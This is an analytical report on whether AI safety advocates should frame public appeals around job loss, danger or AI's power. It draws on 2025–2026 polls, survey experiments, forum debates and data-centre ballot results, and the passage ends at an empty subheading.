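# Choosing a framing for AI risk messages: jobs, danger or power

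## What a framing is, and the three on offer

AI safety is the field that works to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Many people in it want governments to adopt safety measures such as testing before release, incident reporting, a required means of shutdown, or a pause in development. Advocates who want the public's help must decide whether to tell people first that AI will take their jobs, that it is dangerous, or that it is so powerful that it should frighten them. Each is a framing, a choice about which aspect of an issue to put first, and it determines which reasons and remedies the message suggests.

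The classic definition of framing comes from a 1993 article by the communication scholar Robert Entman, cited here in its Danish translation, *Framing* (Entman, 2015). Entman defines framing as picking out some aspects of the world and making them prominent in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example is the Cold War framing of American foreign news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheist aggression the moral wrong and American support for the other side the remedy. Not every framing has all four parts, and one sentence can supply several.

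Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the safer programme as saving 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When they described the same programme as letting 400 people die, 22 percent preferred it. Those two descriptions were equivalent, but messages about AI seldom are. "AI will take your job" and "AI could kill you" are different claims, and either could be true without the other. Entman also reports a survey result that is closer to the case of AI. Most respondents backed the rights of people with AIDS when the question was about civil liberties, and most backed mandatory testing when it was about public health. The framing changed which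 remedy people supported, and an advocate with a particular law in mind has to worry about that. Entman cautions that finding a framing in a text does not show that it changes what readers think, because readers have convictions of their own.

### One fact told three ways

Job loss and catastrophe are already separate framings well outside the safety field. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how news outlets and Twitter users make sense of AI, sorts their vocabulary into small "atomic frames". A job-replacement frame in the news texts includes words like "replace" and "displacing", while an existential-risk frame on Twitter includes "destroy" and "wipe out". Speakers can combine these frames. An entrepreneur might connect graphics chips with a new industrial revolution, while a critic might connect them with a fear of uncontrolled AI.

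Suppose, then, that a company announces a model that does a week of skilled work unaided.

A campaigner who leads with jobs presents AI as a labour-market problem, because employers can now use a machine for work that used to cost a week of an accountant's salary. The fear is that workers will lose their income and students will train for careers that are gone by the time they graduate. The campaigner blames employers who cut staff and the AI companies that sell them the means to do it. The remedies that come to mind are protections for workers, such as retraining, income support or limits on automation. Advocates call harms like job loss or a chatbot hurting a child "proximate", meaning that people already see them or expect them soon in their own lives.

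In the danger framing, the same announcement is about what a system might do in a week with nobody checking it. It might pursue a goal its makers never intended, or help somebody who is planning an attack. The fear is of catastrophe and, in the starkest version, of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The framing also includes warnings about less extreme harms, such as criminals using the model to shut down a hospital network. The blame falls on developers who build systems they cannot control and on people who would misuse them, and the remedies are the safety measures themselves.

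With the power framing, the campaigner emphasizes what AI can do and mentions the harm later or not at all. The campaigner might say that last year's model could do an hour of such work and the current one can do a week, then let listeners extrapolate. The message is meant to make them fear being outmatched or not knowing what comes next. It is vague about what is to blame, which could be the pace of the technology or the industry as a whole. It is also vague about the remedy, so one listener may conclude that somebody should slow AI down and another that their own country should have it first. The complaint that a few billionaires control AI is a different claim, about concentration of power.

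Of the three framings, only danger leads directly to safety measures. A campaigner who has convinced people that AI threatens their jobs still has to explain why it should be tested before release, and one who has impressed them with AI's power has to explain why it needs rules at all. An audience may still respond more strongly to a framing with a weaker logical link to safety measures.

### Where the three-way choice comes from

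The choice between jobs, danger and power comes, in roughly these words, from a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers and their critics debate. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, the post that started the discussion, argues that popular dislike of AI could slow unsafe development and describes three mechanisms.

Public hostility creates a "cultural permission structure" that makes it easier for people with leverage to use it. Muckraking journalists drew on public resentment of the trusts and added to it, which helped Theodore Roosevelt break the trusts up. Whistleblowers are likewise more willing to speak when they expect a good reception. Hostility can also push companies into lip-service, and once they profess concern, activists, investors and regulators have something to hold them to. The post takes oil-company greenwashing as its model. It concedes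 that greenwashing may have neutralized public anger, but argues that the alternative was no change at all, not the shutdown of BP.

The argument relies most on the remaining mechanism, legislative and regulatory friction. Public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them, and much of the stopping happens locally, as with the facial recognition bans in San Francisco and Boston or the resistance to data centres in Northern Virginia. Even a failed proposal can make companies more careful, because they learn that a state senator with a precarious seat may try again. The post therefore recommends raising the profile of job loss, surveillance and automated decision-making, which it says most people fear more viscerally than extinction. It acknowledges uncertainty about which stories will resonate without backfiring.

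Readers questioned this. One pointed to r/accelerate, a Reddit community for people who want AI to arrive faster, and said that most of its members had joined out of annoyance at ill-informed attacks on AI, mainly over art. The reply was that r/accelerate had only about 13,000 members, too few to suggest that hostility converts many people to the other side. Another reader wondered whether ordinary Chinese people might hold the opposite attitude to Americans, in which case an anti-AI message could split a coalition that had to include developers in both countries. This time the reply was a concession. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 80 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products, compared with 34 percent of Americans. The reply added that the right framing was "definitely not 'AI bad'", which would divide people even within the English-speaking world. Maybe it was "AI takes jobs",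 "AI dangerous", or "AI powerful therefore scary".

andyqhan, an Anthropic Fellow and doctoral student at New York University, wrote both replies and, judging by how they defend the post, probably wrote the post too. andyqhan did not choose among the three framings or offer evidence for any of them. The list is still a good one because advocates have tried each option.

### What advocates have led with

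For years, the AI safety community mostly did not address the public. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* (meaning people outside the field) describes a community that preferred closed-door meetings with researchers, executives and policymakers, partly because it feared that publicity would set off a race to build the systems it was worried about. The fear had some basis. The article counts Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about existential risk, among the motives for founding OpenAI.

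When advocates did address the public, they led with danger. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, wrote in *TIME* that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. That May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By Entman's definition, the statement was half a framing. It defined a problem and stressed its gravity, but it named no culprit, and several of the possible culprits had signed it. It also proposed no measure that a legislator could vote for.

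Some advocates were already uneasy about how to deliver such a message. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post written while Microsoft's Bing chatbot was alarming its users, welcomed further scares as openings for the safety community. It praised a podcast guest for keeping to existential risk instead of falling back on lesser, nearer risks. But it also warned against forceful argument and overstated certainty, citing the American climate debate, in which half the public grew more sceptical as the evidence accumulated.

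By 2025 part of the field had concluded that danger was the wrong place to start. Transformer reports that a poll that year by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, found existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper by Trippenbach and colleagues that includes a message test, recommended focusing on proximate harms such as disrupted employment and damage to relationships and mental health. According to the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, also titled *From catastrophic to concrete*, this was because communication centred on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilization. Harm to children became part of the argument when families sued Character.AI, the largest companion chatbot service, over teenagers' deaths, and the company barred under-18s from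 open-ended chat. A later forum post by a technology founder, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, treats such cases as the most likely route to regulation. Others in the field continued to lead with danger, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who took their case to the public in 2025 with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In 2026 the messages appeared side by side. At a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people carried signs such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH", an example of the power framing. An AI-generated picture that accompanied some of the coverage showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". Alex McCoy, an organizer at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would bring hundreds of people to a protest, but extinction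 would not. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, replied in effect that a movement built on those causes would eventually drop existential risk. *AI populism's warning shots* describes a growing outlook among people with no stake in this dispute, in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted", however useful it is to the people resisting it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that the public has a negative view of AI but doubts that warnings had much to do with it. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in August, he attributes it to decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He has an interest in this explanation because he issued many of the warnings himself. If he is right, the audience for all three framings was already suspicious before anyone chose a framing.

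### Worry, support, salience and mobilization

Advocates on each side of this argument cite public opinion, often without saying whether they mean worry, support, salience or mobilization. Worry is the concern people report when a pollster asks how they feel about AI. Support is approval of a particular policy. Salience is how high people rank AI among the issues they care about. Mobilization is getting people to act, for example to sign a petition, call a representative, donate, protest or change their vote.

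American figures show how far apart these can be. In the polling behind *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, 56 percent of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI and jobs. The founder's post cites a Gallup poll of October 2025 in which 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Yet when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 0.5 percent named anything in the category that includes AI. More recently, AI came 29th among Americans' issues in a survey by the pollster David Shor, according to a tweet reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026). The tweet cites social media as a precedent, since Americans have disliked it for ten years and no meaningful political action has followed.

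An extinction warning is the usual example of a message that raises worry and little else. The founder's post reports experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, in which stories of existential risk increased concern about catastrophe. It also reports a separate British trial by the Social Change Lab in which extinction came last among AI harms for willingness to act, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100. A low score does not mean that the message had no effect. Neither result, as reported, covers support for a law or salience, so a complete example has to be imaginary. In one such example, a woman reads that AI could end humanity and tells a pollster the next day that she is more afraid. She has no opinion on a bill to require testing, still ranks rent and health care far above AI, and does not sign a petition.

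A message can also change people's priorities and policy support without measurably changing their concern. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial on climate protest in which people who read an article became more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems and slightly more likely to support three environmental policies. Their concern about climate change and their intentions to act on it did not measurably change, so a poll that asked only about concern would have missed the article's effects.

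## Deciding what support is wanted, for which measure and from whom

By late 2026 most Americans already worried about AI and wanted the government to regulate it, so a new message can raise worry or general support for regulation only a little. It could do more to make AI a higher priority for people, make them more willing to act, or build support for measures that still divide them, such as a pause in development. Advocates need to know which of these is missing, and among whom, before they choose a message about jobs, danger or power.

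### What Americans already think

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 62 percent said it could get out of control and put humankind at risk. This suggests that the jobs framing starts with the larger audience. It had no such lead in another October poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which asked what the government should do. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. People who think a catastrophe unlikely may still want somebody to guard against it. Only about half of adults rated promoting innovation as that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

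In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Asked to choose which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. A danger message that opens with misuse therefore matches a more common worry than one that opens with a machine acting on its own. However, most Americans in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) did fear that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

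Quinnipiac released its poll after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. Even so, the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March, at 53 percent.

Such percentages also depend on which levels of concern a pollster adds together. Quinnipiac's 73 percent includes 35 percent who were only "somewhat" concerned. A Fox News poll that ended on 2 March reported no such middle level, and 52 percent of its respondents were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The difference between 52 and 73 percent is therefore not evidence that fear rose over the summer.

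People also see more harm to the country than to themselves. In another Fox News poll, of 1,001 registered voters in April, 56 percent said AI hurt job creation in the United States and 21 percent said it helped. Asked about their personal lives, 30 percent said AI hurt, 26 percent said it helped and 43 percent saw no difference. This suggests that much of the worry about employment is about other people, or about the future, but the personal question covered more than work, so it does not show that people feel safe in their jobs.

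Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, already worried about both jobs and danger. He was mainly concerned that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own, but he also brought up *The Terminator* and said he had no way to control where AI was going. Another frightening message would probably not get him to call his representative unless it also gave him a reason to think the call would help.

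### How much the wording matters

Support for regulation varies with the question, so a figure like 86 percent is less solid than it looks. The clearest example is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June. The survey asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Five questions made respondents choose between two approaches, and three asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal.

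| Question | For oversight | Opposed, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities? | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch? | 68% | 20% |
| Formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Required review, or voluntary review? | 65% | 22% |
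| Government-led standards, or company-led? | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Support varies by 19 points, but wording doesn't account for all of that range because the questions also differ in substance. Formal review comes closest to being one proposal tested in two wordings. It got 68 percent against a "light touch" and 65 percent on its own, a difference within the survey's 4.2-point margin of error. The highest figure, 78 percent, came from a lopsided choice. The mandatory standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI from evading human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users.

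The alternative offered had a larger effect. The institute tested this most clearly with two questions about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. It worded a local ban the same way in both. Fifty-seven percent chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38 percent did when the alternative came with safeguards.

Opinion on halting advanced AI is even less settled. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it. Sixty-three percent preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, but 21 percent chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. The proposals differ, since "smarter than humans" is a higher threshold than "more powerful than today's", and agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate agreement.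 Even so, a campaigner could cite the survey as evidence that four-fifths of voters want a pause, and an opponent that one-fifth do.

Other polls show the same pattern. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and found that 58 percent opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Quinnipiac offered respondents four positions on the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Between a fifth and a third of the public therefore dependably supports a pause. More people will accept one when the only alternative is doing nothing, but an opponent can win many of them back by offering testing instead.

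### What is left to gain

Support on the Quinnipiac question about independent standards could rise by at most 14 points, and only if a message converted every opponent and every undecided person, which no real message does. A survey experiment on such a popular measure will probably find small effects for all three framings, and advocates could wrongly conclude that the choice between them does not matter. Messages have more room to raise support for less settled proposals. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 percent supported coordinating with other countries on AI standards and 26 percent opposed it, which leaves about a fifth with no view.

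Salience has far more room to grow. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3 percent of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. AI as a whole also ranked low in David Shor's survey. A senator can safely ignore an 86 percent majority if those people all vote based on grocery prices, especially when a well-funded industry is on the other side.

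Even voters who care about AI may not know whom to support on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. In the April Fox News poll, voters split 51 to 46 between Democrats and Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. An advocate who makes AI matter more to voters without naming a bill, or the legislators blocking it, gives them no way to act on that concern when they vote.

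A jobs message might raise the salience of AI by linking it to the economy, an issue people vote on and most voters already rank near the top of their concerns. Advocates who use the danger framing have to convince voters that AI is important in itself, or wait until an accident does. But a voter who sees AI as one more reason why life is expensive may tell a pollster that the economy is the top issue, vote on the economy, and be content with a politician who promises lower prices and never mentions AI.

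### Did AI move votes in November?

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave unusually direct evidence on salience and mobilization, although nearly all of it concerns data centres. Data centres were on the ballot in 41 local contests, and the side opposing development won 40, according to Ballotpedia figures in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The contests were not a representative sample of the country, as 21 were in Ohio alone, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The measures also varied, from outright bans to advisory votes.

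Polls differ on how much AI mattered in the races for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. But Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal surveyed voters after the election, told a *Newsweek* webinar that AI came last among the things that drove their vote, at 1 percent.

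Both can be true, because a voter rating how much one issue mattered can call it major and say the same of several others, while a voter picking what mattered most has to leave nearly everything out. The exit poll shows that data centres were on many people's minds, and Cygnal's figure suggests that few people voted as they did because of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a result in between from its own exit poll, in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

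Some analysts credit opposition to data centres with part of the Democratic victory. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) draws on an August poll of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of data centres, 48 percent intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 percent for the Republican. The association remained after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. This is suggestive, but it cannot show whether opposition to data centres came before the intention to vote Democratic. Donald Trump had championed data centres, so people who had turned against him may have turned against data centres as well.

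Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about data centres, almost all of them negative, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Yet Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. *Reason* magazine, which argues that the issue did matter, suggests that Democrats gained little by attacking data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult races were more willing to try the issue. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect that an AI message will win a seat.

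The groups set up to fight over AI policy had a clearer result. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund that launched with about $100 million in backing, lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered. Funds that favoured AI safety did well, International Business Times reports. Industry money apparently could not overcome public suspicion, though the evidence comes from very few races.

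In Texas, a politician's fear of losing votes over AI was enough to change policy before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development. During 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres, though he lost his seat anyway. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* presents this kind of friction as desirable.

Safety measures are harder to fight for in this way. A town can refuse a data centre, and opponents had mostly local reasons for doing so. In the August survey 28 percent of respondents mentioned environmental harm, 15 percent the quality of life nearby and 10 percent utility bills, while 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers. Nobody in November voted on testing AI before release. Cygnal also asked voters which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and they put AI companies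 and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The same public would therefore probably approve of testing, but the wish for action on AI was not what had brought them to the polls.

### Which framing gives a reason for which measure

An advocate who has chosen a measure can then choose a message that suits it. The table gives the logical link between each framing and six measures.

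| Measure | Jobs framing | Danger framing | Power framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Weak. Safety tests do not look for job losses. | Strong. Tests can catch a dangerous model before people use it. | Partial. It is a reason to find out what a model can do, but not to block it. |
| Incident reporting | Weak, unless the law counts layoffs as incidents. | Strong. Near-misses show regulators what to fix. | Partial. Reports reveal abilities that a company might keep quiet. |
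| Required means of shutdown | None. Switching off a rogue model protects nobody's job. | Strong. It is a defence if a system escapes control. | Partial. People may want to be able to stop something so capable. |
| Pause in development | Partial. It gives workers time, but existing models can still replace them. | Strong, if people believe that nobody can yet make the next models safe. | Divided. Capability is a reason to wait and also a reason to get there first. |
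| Retraining | Strong. It helps workers into other jobs. | None. | Weak. It helps people keep up, but leaves the technology alone. |
| Taxes on AI firms | Strong. The money can support people who lose work. | Weak. A tax may fund inspectors, but it does not make a model safer. | Weak. Concentration of power is a better argument for it. |

The jobs framing is strongest where the danger framing is weakest, but a campaign that wins on jobs could end with a retraining fund and a new tax while companies go on releasing untested models. It could also end with nothing, because the remedies for job loss are unsettled. When the moderator of the *Newsweek* webinar asked how policymakers could respond to workers' fears, Andrew Mamo, who had advised Democratic campaigns, said that nobody had a robust set of answers yet. He mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but conceded that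 such rules would be hard to enforce and that it is difficult to tell when automation has caused a job loss. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the same panel, said that liability law would be inadequate for existential risk and suggested specific safeguards: testing before deployment and incident reporting.

There is some experimental evidence that the setting in which people think about AI affects the kind of regulation they want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent compared pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals that varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design let the researchers estimate how much each feature influenced people's choices.

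Safety mattered most to respondents, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This preference was about as strong for AI in the workplace as for AI in policing or warfare. Respondents wanted governments rather than companies to be in charge of AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace. A message about jobs could therefore leave people wanting safer AI without convincing them that the government should be responsible for it. This inference is tentative, because the experiment did not test campaign messages and its workplace questions covered algorithmic management as well as job loss.

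Lundgren and Tallberg also found a stronger preference for safety among people who thought AI was risky, thought its consequences were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. Messages about danger, power and jobs would encourage roughly those three beliefs, in that order. But people who already hold these beliefs may prefer safety because they differ in other ways, so it does not follow that persuading someone of one of the beliefs would change what they want.

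### Whose support

#### Conservatives and liberals

Republicans are more worried than voters overall that AI will take control of humans, contrary to the usual assumption that the right is relaxed about AI. In a March 2026 Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters, 63 percent of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that this would eventually happen, compared with 58 percent of all Republicans and 52 percent of all voters. Yet in April Fox News found that 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable one. Democrats and independents were also at least 10 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI hurts each area the poll covered, including job creation.

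Many conservatives like AI but fear losing control to it. A warning about control may be a more natural opening for them than a complaint about employers, and the jobs framing may suit Democrats better. This is a guess based on what each group already worries about, and the subgroups in a poll of a thousand people are small. An audience can also find a message obvious and not be moved by it.

Republican worry about AI also provides only limited support for a pause. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The parties are much closer on safety measures short of a pause. The AI Policy Institute found that 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans favoured a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 72 percent of each favoured mandatory safety testing before release.

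The way a test is described can create a partisan gap in support. When the institute asked about safety testing, 72 percent of both Republicans and Democrats supported it. When it asked about national-security testing, support was 65 percent among Republicans and 56 percent among Democrats. The two questions described somewhat different programmes, but the lower Republican figure is a reason for advocates to doubt that saying "national security" will win over conservatives.

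#### Age, sex and income

Polls differ on how age relates to concern about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than those 60 and over. The institute surveyed likely voters, while AP-NORC surveyed all adults, and they asked different questions. Young people may be excited by AI and still think it is coming too fast for them. Age is a poor guide to which framing to use until pollsters ask the same people both questions.

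Young people seem to worry particularly about starting their careers. Mamo heard this fear from younger union members in Michigan, some of whom apparently worried about going into debt for skills that AI would make useless. Persily heard similar fears from Stanford students, including good programmers. A jobs message for this audience would be about getting started in a career rather than being laid off at 50. Young voters are somewhat less supportive of safety measures than voters overall. Seventy-four percent of those under 35 wanted the off switch, compared with 86 percent of all voters, and only half of those under 35 preferred required federal review to a voluntary process.

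The people most worried about AI may not be the most likely to support regulating it. In the institute's survey, 65 percent of women were more concerned than excited, against 47 percent of men, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between gender and support for AI regulation across their seven countries. Similarly, in the March Fox News poll, 59 percent of voters in households earning under $50,000 were concerned about AI taking control, a higher share than average, yet in the seven-country study support for regulation rose with income and education.

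#### China, the United States and elsewhere

Enthusiasm for AI and support for regulating it can go together. Chinese respondents were excited about AI in the Ipsos poll that andyqhan cited, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's study China was among the three countries with the highest agreement that AI requires regulation, along with Britain and the United States. Agreement was somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India, though respondents there were still well in favour.

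The Chinese public differs more on the purpose of the rules. Respondents in the other six countries clearly preferred safety to innovation, most strongly in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China the estimate pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. A message that presents AI as a threat to be restrained would be less well received there than in America. One that presents safety rules as part of using a welcome technology well might do better, but the study tested neither message, and it is hard to know how freely people in China answer questions about regulation by their government.

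Some safety measures need more than one country. A pause is the obvious example, since each government would worry that the others were carrying on. Respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international to national regulation. American respondents had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. An advocate who wants a treaty would have to persuade the public in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, that the rules should be international, because people who agree that AI is dangerous may still prefer national rules.

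## The jobs framing: wide concern, and remedies that may miss the risk

A campaigner who leads with jobs does not have to explain the harm. Most people have lost a job or seen someone close to them lose one, while nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI. The worry also reaches well beyond the workers whose tasks AI does best. In Verasight's survey, job loss was the concern shared most consistently across demographic groups. Lundgren and Tallberg, who studied seven countries, found no significant association between people's occupation and their support for regulating AI, and suggest that workers in all kinds of jobs share the concern. A less encouraging explanation is that people's views on regulation have little to do with their own jobs.

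The jobs framing could also bring in allies that AI safety groups lack. *Automation and Its Discontents*, a philosophy paper by Sterri and Skjelbred on how to win a ban on advanced AI, names labour unions and economic justice organizations as the obvious candidates. It adds employer organizations and the owners of small and medium-sized businesses, if AI threatens them with serious losses. The owner of a six-person accountancy firm may have as much to fear from a cheap AI accountant as the employees do. Few of these people would come to a meeting about extinction. Some groups on the labour left are already interested. One, Working Families Power, has commissioned a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters on AI and jobs.

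But a worry people already have helps an advocate only if a message can turn it into something more, such as support for a measure or willingness to act.

### What a warning about jobs changes

One way to sharpen the worry is to tell people that the threat is close. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 by randomly assigning 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts thought AI could replace people in many occupations, including programming, legal clerical work, teaching and nursing. The predicted year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group read no forecast. Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

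Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Nor did they raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Taken together, people shown any of the three forecasts were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences did not change. The increase was modest, and only the 2060 forecast produced a significant one by itself, according to the university's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers, Menon and Zhang, suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible.

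People had good reason in early 2024 to doubt that AI would replace nurses by 2026. A similar forecast might be more persuasive now, after two more years of progress. The result on policy is more discouraging for advocates, because support for limits on automation, the listed policy closest to slowing AI down, did not rise even though concern did.

A politician's statement had more effect than a forecast. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, run from 10 October to 4 November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician, or none.

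The pessimistic statement was close to a pure jobs framing. In it, the politician said that AI and automation would make some occupations obsolete, reduce employment, worsen conditions and lower wages, while "tech tycoons" took more of the benefits, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced statement combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, gave arguments for or against it, chose policies from a list, and said whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

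| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from the control group, in which 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. A warning about jobs made people more likely to want government intervention. The effect was strongest in Italy, at 10.8 points, compared with 6.3 in the United States and a statistically insignificant 2.7 in Germany. It was no stronger among people already pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the increase in concern about job losses came mostly from people who had been optimistic. The warning may therefore add less concern about job losses in a campaign whose audience is mostly worried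 already.

The warning did not make people measurably more willing to act. The paper's title also says that politicizing AI reduces its potential for mobilization, but only the optimistic and balanced statements had that effect. The estimated effect of the pessimistic statement was close to zero, plus or minus about 2.5 points. A campaigner who mentions AI's benefits to be fair may therefore lose a few signatures.

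The petitions were real, and about 3 percent of the sample signed one, although 43 percent had said they would. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the petition for a balanced approach, 36 percent the one for protecting workers and 12 percent the one for promoting AI. The researchers could not trace signatures back to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects on what people said they would do. Because so few people followed through, even a message that raised stated willingness by several points might add very few signatures.

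Respondents over 65 were an exception. The pessimistic statement raised their willingness to sign the worker-protection petition by 7.7 points. Battiston and colleagues examined many subgroups, so one could stand out by chance. But the result fits another of their findings, that none of the statements significantly changed what working people thought of their own chances of losing a job to technology. Most people over 65 are past the age at which AI could end their careers, so they were presumably worried about someone else's. A message about "your children's first job" may therefore suit them better than one about "your job".

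The policy list also limits what the experiment can show about AI safety, because none of its nine items was a safety measure. They included a tax on robots, a minimum wage, unemployment benefits and retraining. The closest to a safety measure was "stronger regulations on AI and social media", which was about privacy, data collection and face recognition. The researchers grouped it with breaking up technology monopolies, and support for the pair rose slightly after all three statements, including the one that praised AI. This suggests that simply thinking about the subject had an effect, whatever the politician said about jobs.

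All these effects were short-lived. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences. Respondents had seen the message only once, however, whereas a campaign would repeat it. The initial effects were also about twice as large among attentive respondents, who made few mistakes on questions about the statement they had read.

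#### Slowing AI down, or paying for the damage

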